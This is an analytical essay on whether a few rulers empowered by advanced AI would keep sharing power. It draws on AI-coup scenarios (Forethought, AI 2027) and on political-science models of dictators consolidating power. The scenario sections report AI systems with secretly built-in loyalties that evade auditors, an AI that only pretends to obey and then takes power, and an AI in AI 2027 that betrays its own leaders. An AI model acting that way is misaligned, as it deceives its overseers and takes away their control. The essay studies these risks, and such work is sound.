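# Whether a few rulers empowered by AI could go on sharing power, or would give way to one

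## What collective rule is, and how AI could put a few people in charge

Collective rule is government by a few people, none of whom can remove the others at will. Personal rule is government by one person whom no colleague can check or remove. Dictatorships have taken both forms. In his book on authoritarian politics, the political scientist Milan Svolik set out to explain why some dictators establish a personal autocracy and stay for decades, while in other dictatorships leaders change by regular procedure. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently described how a handful of people who control very advanced AI might take over a state, or even the world. Such a group would then have to settle how its members share power.

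A co-ruler is a member of the ruling group with his or her own power base, such as an army corps, a ministry or a company. An insider is an officer, official or engineer whose work a ruler needs but who does not rule. An insider can become a co-ruler by gaining command of enough troops, and a co-ruler who loses that command becomes an insider at best.

A coup is a seizure of state power by soldiers or other members of the elite who use or threaten force. In an executive coup, the head of government removes the checks on their own office. A junta (Spanish for a council) is a committee, usually of military officers, that governs after a coup. A triumvirate, a term from ancient Rome, is rule by three people. Whether a junta or triumvirate rules collectively depends on who can remove whom. Rule is collective if no member can expel another alone, although several may join forces to do so. A junta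 whose chairman can dismiss the other members is therefore a form of personal rule.

### A bargain that nobody can enforce

Most dictators do not control enough resources to govern alone, so they give notables a share in government in exchange for their support (Boix and Svolik 2009). But no independent authority can guarantee that the ruler and his allies will divide the spoils as they agreed.

Business partners who have a dispute can go to court, and the police can enforce the ruling. People who hold supreme power have no such recourse. A ruler can ignore a court that has no force behind it, and if the court does have enough force to compel him, whoever commands that force now holds supreme power and someone must restrain them in turn.

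A bargain among rulers holds only while each expects to lose by breaking it, and their relative strength changes over time. A general may sincerely promise to consult his colleagues next year, but by then he may command more troops, and nothing will oblige him to keep his promise. Because his colleagues can foresee this, they have a reason to move against him before he has done anything, and he has a reason to act before they do.

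Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast in which an American company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI, imagine how the same reasoning would run among people who control a powerful AI. Neither the company executive nor the President in their example thinks of himself as a usurper. The executive reasons that the President may soon decree that the AIs obey him personally, so the executives must act first and work out the rest later. The President reasons that nobody elected the chief executive who controls the AIs today, so he must act first himself.

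### How a small group could come to rule through AI

Besides each other, rulers need soldiers to obey them, civil servants to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power even under a dictatorship. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if AI removed this dependence. They consider AI that can run robots and that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, they estimate, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

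They name three risk factors:

- Leaders could acquire an AI workforce with singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one person rather than an office or the law.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the institution that uses them while working for somebody else.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the AI capabilities that help most in a coup, leaving everyone else unable to match them.

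The three reinforce one another. A chief executive might first replace his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He could then order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, including systems eventually sold to an army. Exclusive access would make this easier, because outside auditors with weaker AI might not find the hidden loyalty. Exclusive access could also arise without any plot. Training costs are rising and governments may merge rival projects, which would leave fewer organisations building the most advanced AI, and automation would leave fewer people inside each one with a reason to work with the best models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, where power could accumulate without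 outsiders noticing.

Forethought describes several routes to a coup. Once an army relies on autonomous weapons, a head of state whom the weapons obey could order them to seize power, a developer could use loyalties secretly built into them, or a group with far better cyber capabilities could hack them. Plotters might also bypass the existing army and secretly build their own force in automated factories. They would not need to control every unit, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Superior AI could also help with older methods of taking power, such as propaganda and the slow removal of constitutional checks.

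The report is about seizures of power by "a small group, or just a single person", but one man ends up in charge in four of the five invented takeovers that illustrate its argument. In the fifth, a cadre of officers, some of whom hold the clearances for the best cyber tools, sets up an interim government. A group seems more likely to take over when no one person has everything a takeover requires. In AI 2027, for example, the President wants to merge the American AI companies into one project and needs their leaders not to fight him in court, so he gives them a share of control.

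All this describes a possible future. Forethought wrote in 2025 that each risk factor required AI much more advanced than any that existed then, and that the two kinds of loyalty also required governments and armies to deploy it widely. It acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts. It also expects developers to come under pressure to make AI follow the law, so it does not expect AI to obey a leader blindly by default. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but also lists ways in which power might stay spread out. For example, AI that improves AI might produce no runaway lead, or competition might put strong models in many hands.

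The case rests mostly on argument and invented scenarios, though history supports particular steps, such as the few battalions. It also depends on the AI actually obeying the plotters. Forethought notes that if the AI only pretends to obey, the coup might succeed for a while, but the AI systems might then take power for themselves, leaving no co-rulers to share it.

### Separate AI systems and a shared AI system

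If a small group ruled through AI, each co-ruler could command a separate AI system, or several co-rulers could direct a shared one together.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenBrain leads the AI race and two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each one month behind. Suppose the heads of the three companies took over a country together and each kept his own AI. Each could use it to guard against the other two, to design weapons or to look for weaknesses in their defences. They would not have to trust a shared AI, but they would have to watch the capability lead, which is how far one co-ruler's AI is ahead of the others'.

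That lead can look different when measured in months than when measured as a ratio. At one point in AI 2027, the Chinese project is only two months behind the American one, but its AI speeds up research tenfold while the American AI speeds it up 25-fold. Soon afterwards, the American project is making a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. At that pace, two months of research would equal more than eight years of ordinary progress.

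For a shared system the best picture is the Oversight Committee in AI 2027. It begins as a joint board of company leaders and government representatives. After the merger of the American projects it has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, the President among them. The members share control through rules about the AI itself:

- Any change to the Spec, the written document that sets out the AI's goals and principles, needs sign-off from the full committee.
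- The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of everyone's dealings with the AI, and so can the members' staff and AI assistants. (The public's use of weaker models is exempt.)

Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that an order with the committee's formal approval outranks an order from any individual project leader.

The open logs are meant to stop a member from getting superhuman help in a plot against the others, and in the story they have some effect. When an election approaches, no committee member can secretly get campaign advice for a favourite candidate. The members argue about it and end up giving both major parties the same access, as much from fear that a colleague might go to the press as from principle.

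Equal rights on paper are not enough, though, because whoever builds and maintains the machine can make it favour them. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which the United States puts its AI development under a council of nine. One company, Apex AI, holds only three of the seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which all favour Apex in ways too subtle for weaker models to detect. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a partner company could take over the council outright, but they do not, because it already decides as they wish. Collective rule has ended by the definition at the start of this section, although nobody has lost a seat.

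Rulers who start with separate AI systems might also end up sharing one. Late in AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design a common successor, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only that successor. The Chinese leaders accept this without knowing that their own AI has betrayed them, and they lose power around 2030. A co-ruler with a separate system does not depend on his colleagues' engineers, but he still has to know whether his own AI is loyal.

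### Why the number of rulers matters

Work on AI and power often groups rule by one person with rule by a few. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, for instance, covers "a single actor or small group of actors". The two differ because several rulers can block a colleague who is cruel or simply mistaken, while a sole ruler has no colleague who could do so. The difference may still look slight to people outside the government, since they have no say in either case.

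In AI 2027, the outcome depends on a committee vote. Researchers warn that OpenBrain's most capable AI may be working against the company, other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and China is close behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the alternative ending, the project races on and the AI eventually kills everyone. A single chief executive in a hurry could have chosen to race on without persuading anyone. AI 2027 also says a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. The events are fictional and prove nothing about real committees, but the mechanism is ordinary, since more people have to agree to a bad decision before a committee can make it.

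The number of rulers also affects which values shape the future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who hold it. Diversity allows moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them in return for what matters more. But a ruler who can block an atrocity can usually also block a sensible reform, and co-rulers with their own armies can go to war. The members of a group may also all want the same cruel thing. Writers disagree about how a sole ruler would probably behave. The main argument for several rulers is that they can correct mistakes, which would matter more if AI made governments last. Forethought warns that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by deploying AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. People could then no longer count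 on a ruler's death to end a bad policy.

The protection lasts only while power is shared. A veto is only as strong as what its holder can do when a colleague ignores it. AI 2027 predicts that if its Oversight Committee one day decided to keep its power permanently, members who objected could be purged, be outvoted or settle for smaller concessions. The summary of AI 2027 adds that rulers with fully loyal AIs would no longer have to listen to the law, the public or even their previous allies.

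Whether a few rulers with AI would go on sharing power therefore depends on two questions, which call for different evidence. The first is whether collective rule tends to collapse into personal rule, and how quickly. Past dictatorships and formal models can help answer that. The second is whether AI would change the rate. It might speed the collapse by letting one ruler govern without the others, or slow it by making plots easier to detect. It might also freeze whatever arrangement existed when it arrived. In that case, who held power in the first few months would matter much more than a tendency toward personal rule that usually takes ten years to take full effect.

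## How a leader outgrows the threat from his allies

Co-rulers have no court to appeal to, but they can threaten to remove a colleague who takes more than his share. Collective rule lasts only as long as he believes the threat. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models mathematically how the threat can weaken. In the model, a dictator needs the backing of a ruling coalition of allies. He can exploit his position to gain power at their expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

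This contest can produce two kinds of regime. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader, so he has to keep them reasonably content. This resembles collective rule, although one man is already ahead of the others. In an established autocracy, the allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove him, and the regime is one of personal rule.

### How the model works

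At the start, the leader and his allies each control some of the regime's offices, money and armed force. The leader decides whether to try to take more, for example by putting a friend in command of the capital's garrison or moving oil revenue into a fund that only he can spend. His allies see only some of what he does and cannot see his intentions. They have to judge him by signs such as an unexplained transfer or a rumour from the finance ministry. These signs are unreliable, so the allies sometimes suspect a leader who is not seeking more power and often fail to notice one who is.

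The allies then choose between rebelling and waiting. A failed coup may get them killed, and even a successful one may remove a leader who was keeping the bargain. So they don't rebel on weak evidence, and if the leader really was taking more than his share, he keeps what he took.

A leader who gains influence at his allies' expense also becomes harder for them to overthrow, because in the setting Svolik describes, people have political influence only if they can back it with a credible threat of violence. The allies start the next round with worse odds, so they need stronger evidence before a coup is worth the risk, which lets the leader take a little more. If he survives enough rounds, no evidence will persuade them to attempt a coup, because they would probably lose.

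*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), a review of the field, traces the result to two conditions that must hold together. The allies have imperfect information about what the leader is doing, and neither side can make binding promises. If the allies could see every power grab as it happened, they could punish the first one while they were still strong. If the leader could bind himself to the original division of power, they would not need to watch him. The allies also have a commitment problem. They would like the leader to believe that they will revolt over even a small violation, but he knows that when one happens they will prefer not to risk their lives.

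Luck matters a lot in this account. Two equally ambitious leaders may take the same first step, and one falls because an aide leaks the plan while the other rules for thirty years. This would help explain why dictators' tenures vary so much. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find in *Personalism in Dictatorships* that dictators stayed in office for 8.8 years on average, but the median was only five, so a minority who stayed for decades must be pulling the average up. That pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if some leaders were more able than others, so it is weak evidence for this mechanism.

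The model starts with a leader, but a triumvirate may not have one at first. Even so, somebody usually chairs the meetings or controls appointments, as Stalin did when he was general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, and that person has chances to gain power that his colleagues lack.

### Why small grabs go unpunished

Some arithmetic makes the logic easier to see. The rule and numbers here are a simplified illustration and do not come from Svolik's model.

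Suppose the allies together hold a share *s* of the regime's power, and the leader cuts it to *s′*. If they rebel, they have a probability *p* of gaining a share *R*, and otherwise get nothing. Rebellion is therefore worth *p* × *R* on average, and the allies accept the cut if *s′* is larger than *p* × *R*. Let *R* be 0.7, since a coup does some damage and whoever leads the next government will want a share.

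| Cut in the allies' share | Chance that a coup succeeds (*p*) | Value of rebelling (*p* × 0.7) | What the allies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Accept |
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 | Accept |
| 0.3 to 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.21 | Accept |
| 0.5 to 0.22 in one step | 0.5 | 0.35 | Rebel |

The leader can cut the allies' share from 0.5 to 0.22 in three steps, but not in one. Each cut weakens the allies and makes the next one safe, so they never have a good moment to fight.

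An obvious objection is that the allies should have seen this coming. Suppose each step lasts a year. If they accept all three cuts, their shares over three years add up to 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.22 = 0.92. If they rebel at the start, they can expect 0.35 a year, or 1.05 in total. Patient allies would therefore rebel at the first cut, even though accepting it would leave them better off that year than a coup would.

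Secrecy helps the leader because his allies may only suspect that he has begun to cheat. Suppose that if he is honest, they will keep 0.5 in each of the three years, for a total of 1.5. Let *q* be the probability that he is cheating. Waiting is worth 0.92*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 1.05 from rebelling now as long as *q* is below about 0.78. So even far-sighted allies should hold back until they are about 78% sure. If they can count on learning the truth after a year and rebelling then, when a coup still has a 40% chance of success, the threshold rises to about 83%. The allies have the least evidence early on, when rebelling would serve them best.

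Anything that makes a power grab easier to see, such as a rule that the leader must consult a committee before dismissing a general, would help the allies become that confident sooner.

### Why allies fail to act together

The argument so far has treated the allies as a single actor, but real allies first have to find out who else would move against the leader. A general who asks whether a minister would support a coup risks his life, because the minister could report him. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that regime members who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even where he shares power widely.

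The allies may also fail to act even when they trust each other completely. All of them are safer if someone stops the leader, but whoever does it bears the risk. Each is tempted to leave it to the others, and the temptation grows with the number of people who could stop him.

Game theorists call the simplest version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Any one of *n* allies can stop the leader. Every ally gains *b* if someone does, and any ally who acts loses *c*. If they all hold back with the same probability *x*, an ally is indifferent between acting and waiting when *x* to the power *n* − 1 equals *c*/*b*. If *c* is half of *b*, each of two allies holds back half the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 25%. With ten allies, each holds back about 93% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 46%, so the larger group is less likely to stop the leader. Most coups need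 several participants, which the game leaves out, so real groups also face a coordination problem.

In dictatorships since 1946, army officers have attempted fewer coups where the ruling party was strong, and party officials have attempted fewer where the army was strong. Each group may have been relying on the other to act against the leader, or each may equally have feared that the other would side with him. The coup record alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

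Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model of divide and rule in which the ruler threatens to take revenue from any group that opposes him and give it to the groups that support him. He can credibly threaten every group at once, so he stays in power and keeps the revenue himself. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz similarly argue that if a junta or party was already split when it took power, the dictator can bargain with each faction separately. The factions then compete by accepting less in return for their support.

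### Measuring personal power

By Svolik's count, government insiders remove dictators more often than anyone else does. In his figures for 1946 to 2008, which Gehlbach and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

To study how leaders escape the threat, researchers need a measure of how much power a leader has gathered. The one they use most in this work is the personalism index that Geddes, Wright and Frantz built. Coders answer eight questions about each dictator in each year. Four of them concern the security forces:

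- whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus
- whether he has created a paramilitary force or guard that is loyal to him
- whether he promotes officers for their loyalty or because they belong to his own group
- whether he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial

The other four concern the government and the ruling party:

- whether people need to be personally loyal to him to get high office
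- whether he has created a new party to support him
- whether he chooses the party's executive committee
- whether that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions

A statistical model then combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1. It treats personal power as a hidden trait and estimates it from a leader's visible acts, much as examiners use similar models to estimate a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers.

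None of the questions directly covers whether the leader's colleagues could still remove him. If the score is high, they probably could not. A middling score is harder to interpret, because a leader may have filled the ministries with friends while a field marshal with his own troops can still block his decisions.

### What happens after a failed coup

Going by Svolik's model, a leader would gain power slowly and in secret. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, object that he cannot hide many of the important moves, such as setting up a new presidential guard. They think that the big gains come in bursts, when his allies can see what is happening but cannot do much about it, and that a failed coup often creates such a moment.

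Timoneda and colleagues give several reasons why a failed coup can strengthen a leader against his allies. The plotters have exposed themselves, so he knows whom to remove. A second attempt would also be harder because he is now on full alert. Insiders who stayed out of the plot have learned that a rival faction might take over and exclude them, so they have a reason to help protect the leader even if he becomes stronger than they would like. The failure may also show that he is more powerful than people thought, although Timoneda and colleagues caution that many coups fail through bad luck or incompetence.

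In the simplified example, if a failed coup reduces the chance that the next one succeeds from 0.5 to 0.3, rebellion is worth only 0.21 to the allies. The leader can then openly cut their share from 0.5 to 0.22 in a single step, which they would have fought a month earlier.

The main illustration is Libya, where a ruling committee turned into one man's government. Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the monarchy in September 1969 and governed through a Revolutionary Command Council of 12 officers, with Gaddafi as chairman. The council's membership stayed roughly the same for about six years. For several of those years, Gaddafi seemed to be losing ground. He handed the premiership to a fellow member in 1972 and gave up his last administrative post in 1974, though he remained commander-in-chief. In 1975, a faction of the council and several army officers tried to overthrow him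 and failed. Purges cut the council to five members, and the regime formally abolished it in 1977. Gaddafi moved members of his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive army and security posts. After putting down another coup attempt in 1980 with the help of East German advisers, he built up paramilitary units to balance the regular army.

Timoneda and colleagues then tested the idea on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, with 139 failed coups. In an ordinary year without a coup attempt, a dictator's personalism score rose by 0.009 on average. In a year when he survived one, it rose by 0.06, more than six times as much. At the ordinary rate a leader would need over a century to cross the whole scale, so those who became strongmen must have had much faster years. (The ordinary rate also averages in dictators who already had high scores and little room to climb.)

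The researchers compared the same leader in the three years before and the three years after a failed coup, because coups may be more common under leaders who were already grabbing power. They also allowed for military spending, oil income, economic growth and income per person. Personalism was 0.073 higher after the failed coup using one dataset of coups and 0.066 higher using another. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars produced no similar rise. This supports the researchers' explanation, because those threats usually come from outside the regime and reveal little about which colleagues are disloyal.

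Comparing each leader with himself at different times removes fixed differences between leaders, but it cannot rule out that some plotters struck because they saw a power grab beginning. Part of the later rise in power would then come from a plan already under way. The researchers tried to address this by adding leaders whom a coup did overthrow, since chance partly decides which attempts succeed, and the estimated effect grew. Over dictators' whole tenures, the effect was weaker, between about 0.04 and 0.06 with the controls added, and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that a failed coup changes when leaders gather power seems clearer than the evidence that it changes how much they eventually gather.

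Other researchers have argued that a leader who survives a coup may instead share power to remove the grievances behind it. Timoneda and colleagues reply that this would give his allies more means to organise against him. They also cite a later replication in which successful coups sometimes led to democracy but failed ones did not.

### The order in which leaders take power

Dictators most often begin by appointing loyalists rather than by arresting rivals. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced which of the index's eight parts came first for each dictator between 1950 and 2010. In the security forces, 139 dictators began only by appointing loyalists, and 84% of those did so in their first year. Another 89 combined these appointments with a second step from the start; 46 took personal control of the security apparatus, and 43 purged officers. Only seven began with a purge alone, and they lasted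 3.7 years on average. In the government and party, appointing loyalists was again by far the most common first step.

These results may help reconcile Svolik's account with the objection that power grabs are visible. Colleagues can see a promotion without knowing its purpose, because every leader has to appoint somebody, and a new commander may be both the president's cousin and a competent soldier. A purge is much harder to explain away. If leaders mostly begin with acts whose purpose is unclear, that uncertainty can protect them without any real secrecy.

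The steps that follow can be years apart. Alfredo Stroessner, the dictator of Paraguay, began to fill posts with loyalists in his third year in power and gained full control of his party in his thirteenth. The 29 dictators whose second military step was a purge took that step about six years after their first. They stayed in power for 16 years on average, compared with less than seven for dictators who never took a second military step.

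A dictator can only purge his officers in his seventh year if he is still in office then, so the group of late purgers leaves out everyone who fell early. We therefore can't conclude that a well-timed purge adds nine years to a career. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda acknowledge this problem, noting that leaders with short tenures have less time to accumulate power. Their figures are good evidence of the usual order of events, but much weaker evidence of which steps keep a leader in office.

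In *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Cheung (2024) argues that a leader consolidates power through piecemeal seizures. The order of the steps is central to this explanation, because the leader chooses each move partly for the moves it will make possible later. Cheung criticises the standard account for making a strongman's rise depend on his rivals' failure to stop him, as if he had merely been lucky. That account therefore has trouble explaining leaders who started out weak, among strong colleagues and established institutions, and won anyway.

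Mahathir Mohamad, who became prime minister of Malaysia in 1981, is one of Cheung's examples. His party, the United Malays National Organisation, made decisions collectively and had a long record of backing candidates without letting them dominate it. From the mid-1980s Mahathir made personal appointments, changed the party's rules and created ways to make policy outside the usual channels. The party's rules put more obstacles in his way, but he overcame them in about a decade, and by the late 1990s he was able to depose his deputy, his main challenger.

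To test the idea more widely, Cheung recorded the strategies of 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004 and fitted a Markov model, which estimates how likely a leader is to move from one strategy to another. Leaders' strategies depended on what they had done before, more than outside circumstances alone could explain. This does not prove that anyone planned the sequence, because leaders might take the easy steps first only because the hard ones are not yet possible.

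Svolik and Cheung disagree less than it first appears. A series of small seizures works only if the allies let each one pass, and Svolik's model explains why they might. Cheung adds that some seizures matter more than others. In the simplified example, taking either the fisheries ministry or the command of the palace guard might reduce the allies' share by a tenth, but only taking the guard makes a coup much less likely to succeed. A leader who takes the guard first can then take the rest more easily. The size of a concession is therefore a poor guide to its danger, and his allies should worry most about losing whatever they would need to remove him.

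Some leaders also start with an advantage their colleagues had no chance to prevent. Timoneda and colleagues review work finding that founding presidents and coup leaders are less likely to build institutions that would limit them. Oil income lets a ruler buy support without giving up power, and foreign backing can protect him. Soviet sponsors, for example, helped client regimes adopt measures against coups.

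### How often the process goes all the way

Many leaders stop partway. Of the 287 dictators whose first military step Escribà-Folch and Timoneda classify, 196 never took a separate second one. For civilian steps, the figure is 153 of 209. Some had combined two steps at the start, and many lost office before they could do more. Even so, these figures are not evidence that one power grab leads automatically to the next. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026), who introduce a special issue of *Democratization* on personalization, likewise treat it as a gradual process that need not end in personalist rule. They also find it in democracies, where it weakens checks on the executive.

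Of the 466 dictators, 93 made none of the eight moves. Of these, Leonid Brezhnev lasted longest, leading the Soviet Union for 18 years, followed by Sangoulé Lamizana of Burkina Faso with 14. The other 91 lasted 2.7 years on average.

These figures follow individual leaders, and a ruling group can outlive its chairman, so they don't prove that dictators must grab power or fall. A junta that replaced its president every three years, as its members had agreed, would appear in the data as a string of weak dictators with short careers, even though power-sharing had worked perfectly. If the same junta let one president stay for 20 years, he would appear as a success. The figures therefore make collective rule look more fragile than it may be.

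None of these studies reports what share of regimes that began as collective rule became personal rule, or how soon. That would be the most useful number for judging whether a few rulers would go on sharing power. The researchers start from lists of dictatorships that name a leader for each year, so they record a council of equals from its first day as a dictator with a low score. They count Gaddafi as Libya's leader from 1969, when he chaired a council of 12.

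The personalism index can also miss short periods of collective rule, because its coders assess each regime as it stands on 1 January. If five officers seized power in February and one of them had expelled the other four by November, the regime would first be scored as a personal dictatorship. Missing such cases makes collective rule look safer than it was, because it hides collapses into personal rule. If a second coup removed all five officers in the summer, they might not appear in the index at all. Missing groups that ended in this way makes collapse into personal rule look more common than it was. Nobody knows which kind of omission happens more often.

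The high proportion of leaders who appointed loyalists in their first year is ambiguous for the same reason. Some may have outmanoeuvred their partners within months, while others may never have had partners who could stop them. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to list every group that seized power together, including those that lasted only weeks, and work out who in each could have removed whom on the day it took power.

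## Why three rulers can hold together where two cannot

Without such a list, much of the answer to how ruling groups end has to come from theory. In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that a junta shrinks to one man. This could happen through a series of purges, each of which initially benefits everyone who joins it. Three of five officers can expel the other two and take over their ministries and troops. Two of those three can then expel the third, and the stronger of the last two can expel the weaker.

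*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that the officers think ahead. An officer invited to join a purge will consider what would happen to him afterwards. If he would be the next victim, he should refuse, and the purge may fail without his troops, so the members' distrust of each other can keep the group together.

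Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, so their model lacks the secrecy that protects the leader in Svolik's. The only question is who will side with whom. Like Svolik, they assume that nobody can make a binding promise, including a promise not to expel a colleague later.

### When a group can take over and when it can last

Each ruler in the model has an amount of power, which we can think of as guns, and the power of a group is the sum of its members' power. To expel the others, attackers must exceed the elimination threshold, which is a share of the group's total power. Acemoglu and colleagues write it as α and set it at one half or more. A smaller group *Y* inside a larger group *X* is *winning* if

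power of *Y* > α × power of *X*

In the examples below α is one half, so attackers need a majority of the power. (A higher threshold makes some groups more stable and others less so.)

A winning group can take over, but some of its members may then expel the rest. A group is *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller group that is both winning and self-enforcing. A single ruler counts as self-enforcing because he has no colleagues who could expel him. Whether a larger group is self-enforcing depends only on the smaller groups within it, so the definition is not circular.

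The model also assumes that each ruler wants to belong to the final ruling group and, among the possible groups, prefers the one in which he has the largest share of the power. In the simplest case, the members divide the country's resources in proportion to their guns. Because promises are not binding, a ruler with power 10 can't win over a ruler with power 1 by offering him half of everything.

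The final ruling group can then be found by working upwards from the smallest groups:

1. Count every single ruler as self-enforcing.
2. Take each pair, then each group of three, and so on. For each, list the smaller groups inside it that are winning and self-enforcing.
3. If the list is empty, the group is self-enforcing and nobody leaves.
4. If the list is not empty, the group on it with the least total power expels everyone else.

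The last step picks the weakest group because its members get the largest shares. Any two groups that each hold a majority have at least one member in common, and any shared member will choose the group with less total power because his own power is a larger share of that total.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe the bargaining move by move. A randomly chosen ruler proposes a smaller group that includes him, and the people he names vote one after another. Those he leaves out count as voting against. If the supporters have enough power, they expel everyone outside the proposed group for good. If not, another ruler makes a proposal, and once every ruler's proposal has failed, the group stays as it is. Each round of expulsions leaves the remaining rulers slightly worse off. When no two groups have exactly equal power, far-sighted rulers always end up with the group that the procedure picks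 out, after one purge at most, whereas Tullock's junta shrinks one member at a time.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose three rulers, A, B and C, have powers 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so expelling anyone takes more than 6, which any two rulers have together but none has alone. If A and B expelled C, the total would fall to 7, and B, with more than half of it, would then expel A. A foresees this and refuses to join B, although a lasting partnership would raise his share from 25% to about 43%. In each of the other two pairs, the weaker ruler refuses for the same reason, so all three rulers stay.

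Two rulers have no such protection, because unless they are exactly equal, the stronger has more than half of their combined power and can expel the other.

A third ruler helps only if no ruler has more power than the other two combined. With powers 3, 4 and 8, the strongest ruler expels both colleagues without needing an ally. The weakest ruler must therefore have more power than the gap between the other two, but he need not be strong. If his colleagues have powers 10 and 11, a third ruler with power 2 is enough to keep the group together.

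If a fourth ruler with power 10 joins the group of 3, 4 and 5, the total rises to 22, and he falls just short of the majority he would need to rule alone. He can offer to form a trio with any two of the others, but he would have more power than the two combined and could expel them next. The safer choice for the other three is to expel him, so the strongest ruler is removed. Their combined power of 12 is enough to do this, and they already know that they can last as a trio.

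| Powers | Attackers need more than | Final ruling group |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 11 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 11.5 | 4, 7, 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 21 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 |

The strongest ruler does not always lose. If four rulers have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest can join the two middle rulers to expel the weakest. Those two have a combined power of 11, one more than his.

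More power can make a ruler worse off. If a fourth ruler joins three whose powers are 3, 4 and 5, the three expel him if his power is between 5 and 12, and he rules alone if it is above 12. If his power is 4.5, he replaces the ruler with 5, because the other two would rather share with somebody weaker. A ruler with a power of 10 would therefore be safer if he could publicly give up more than half of it before the bargaining began. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that rulers might want to do this, though a real ruler would have to be very sure how powerful he and the others were before he disarmed.

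### Why one death can bring down the group

A self-enforcing group can usually survive small changes in its members' power. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a majority threshold, the group stops being self-enforcing whenever one member is added or removed.

When two self-enforcing groups with no members in common merge, one of them has more than half of the combined power unless they tie. Since that group can last on its own, it will expel the other, so the merged group is not self-enforcing. Adding a newcomer to a self-enforcing group is a merger of this kind, because one person counts as a self-enforcing group. The same reasoning shows that when a member of a self-enforcing group dies, the survivors are not self-enforcing. If they were, the original group would have been a merger between them and the member who died, and so could not have been self-enforcing.

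The five rulers in the last row of the table show how drastic the effect can be. The strongest has power 20, just under the 21 he would need to rule alone. The other four have 22 between them, but they will not unite against him, because 3, 4 and 5 would then expel 10, and 10 knows it. If any of the four weaker rulers dies, 20 has a majority and expels the rest. If 20 dies instead, then 3, 4 and 5 expel 10. (Acemoglu and colleagues devised the example with Stalin's Politburo in mind.)

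When rulers are almost equally strong, so that a larger group always has more power than a smaller one, only certain sizes last: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, each twice the previous number plus one. A group of four shrinks to three, because three of them have a majority and can last. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. In a group of seven, three rulers are too few to expel the others, and any four, five or six who did so would then shrink to three themselves, so all seven stay. The committee that votes 6–4 in AI 2027 has ten voting members. If they had nearly equal power and could expel one another, the model implies that the seven weakest would remove the three strongest.

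If the rulers have exactly equal power, the result reverses, and two can hold together where three cannot. Any two of the three can expel the third. Neither of the remaining two can then expel the other, because that takes more than half of their combined power and each has exactly half. Two armies are hardly ever exactly equal, but two votes on a committee are, so it matters whether co-rulers could enforce their votes or would have to fall back on their armies.

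### Short-sighted rulers

Acemoglu and his co-authors returned to Tullock's claim in 2009 and accepted that he is right if the rulers are short-sighted. In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, a short-sighted ruler 3 compares his 25% share with the 43% he would get beside ruler 4, and joins 4 in purging 5. A ruler who considers the risk that 4 will then expel him could make the same mistake. If expulsion would leave him with nothing, the offer is worth taking whenever he thinks the probability that 4 will keep faith is above 7/12, or about 58%. An old friendship or a marriage between their families might persuade him of that.

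Trust between two rulers therefore endangers the third. If 3 and 4 could rely on each other, they would expel 5 at once, so the trio is stable only while no two of its members could form a stable pair.

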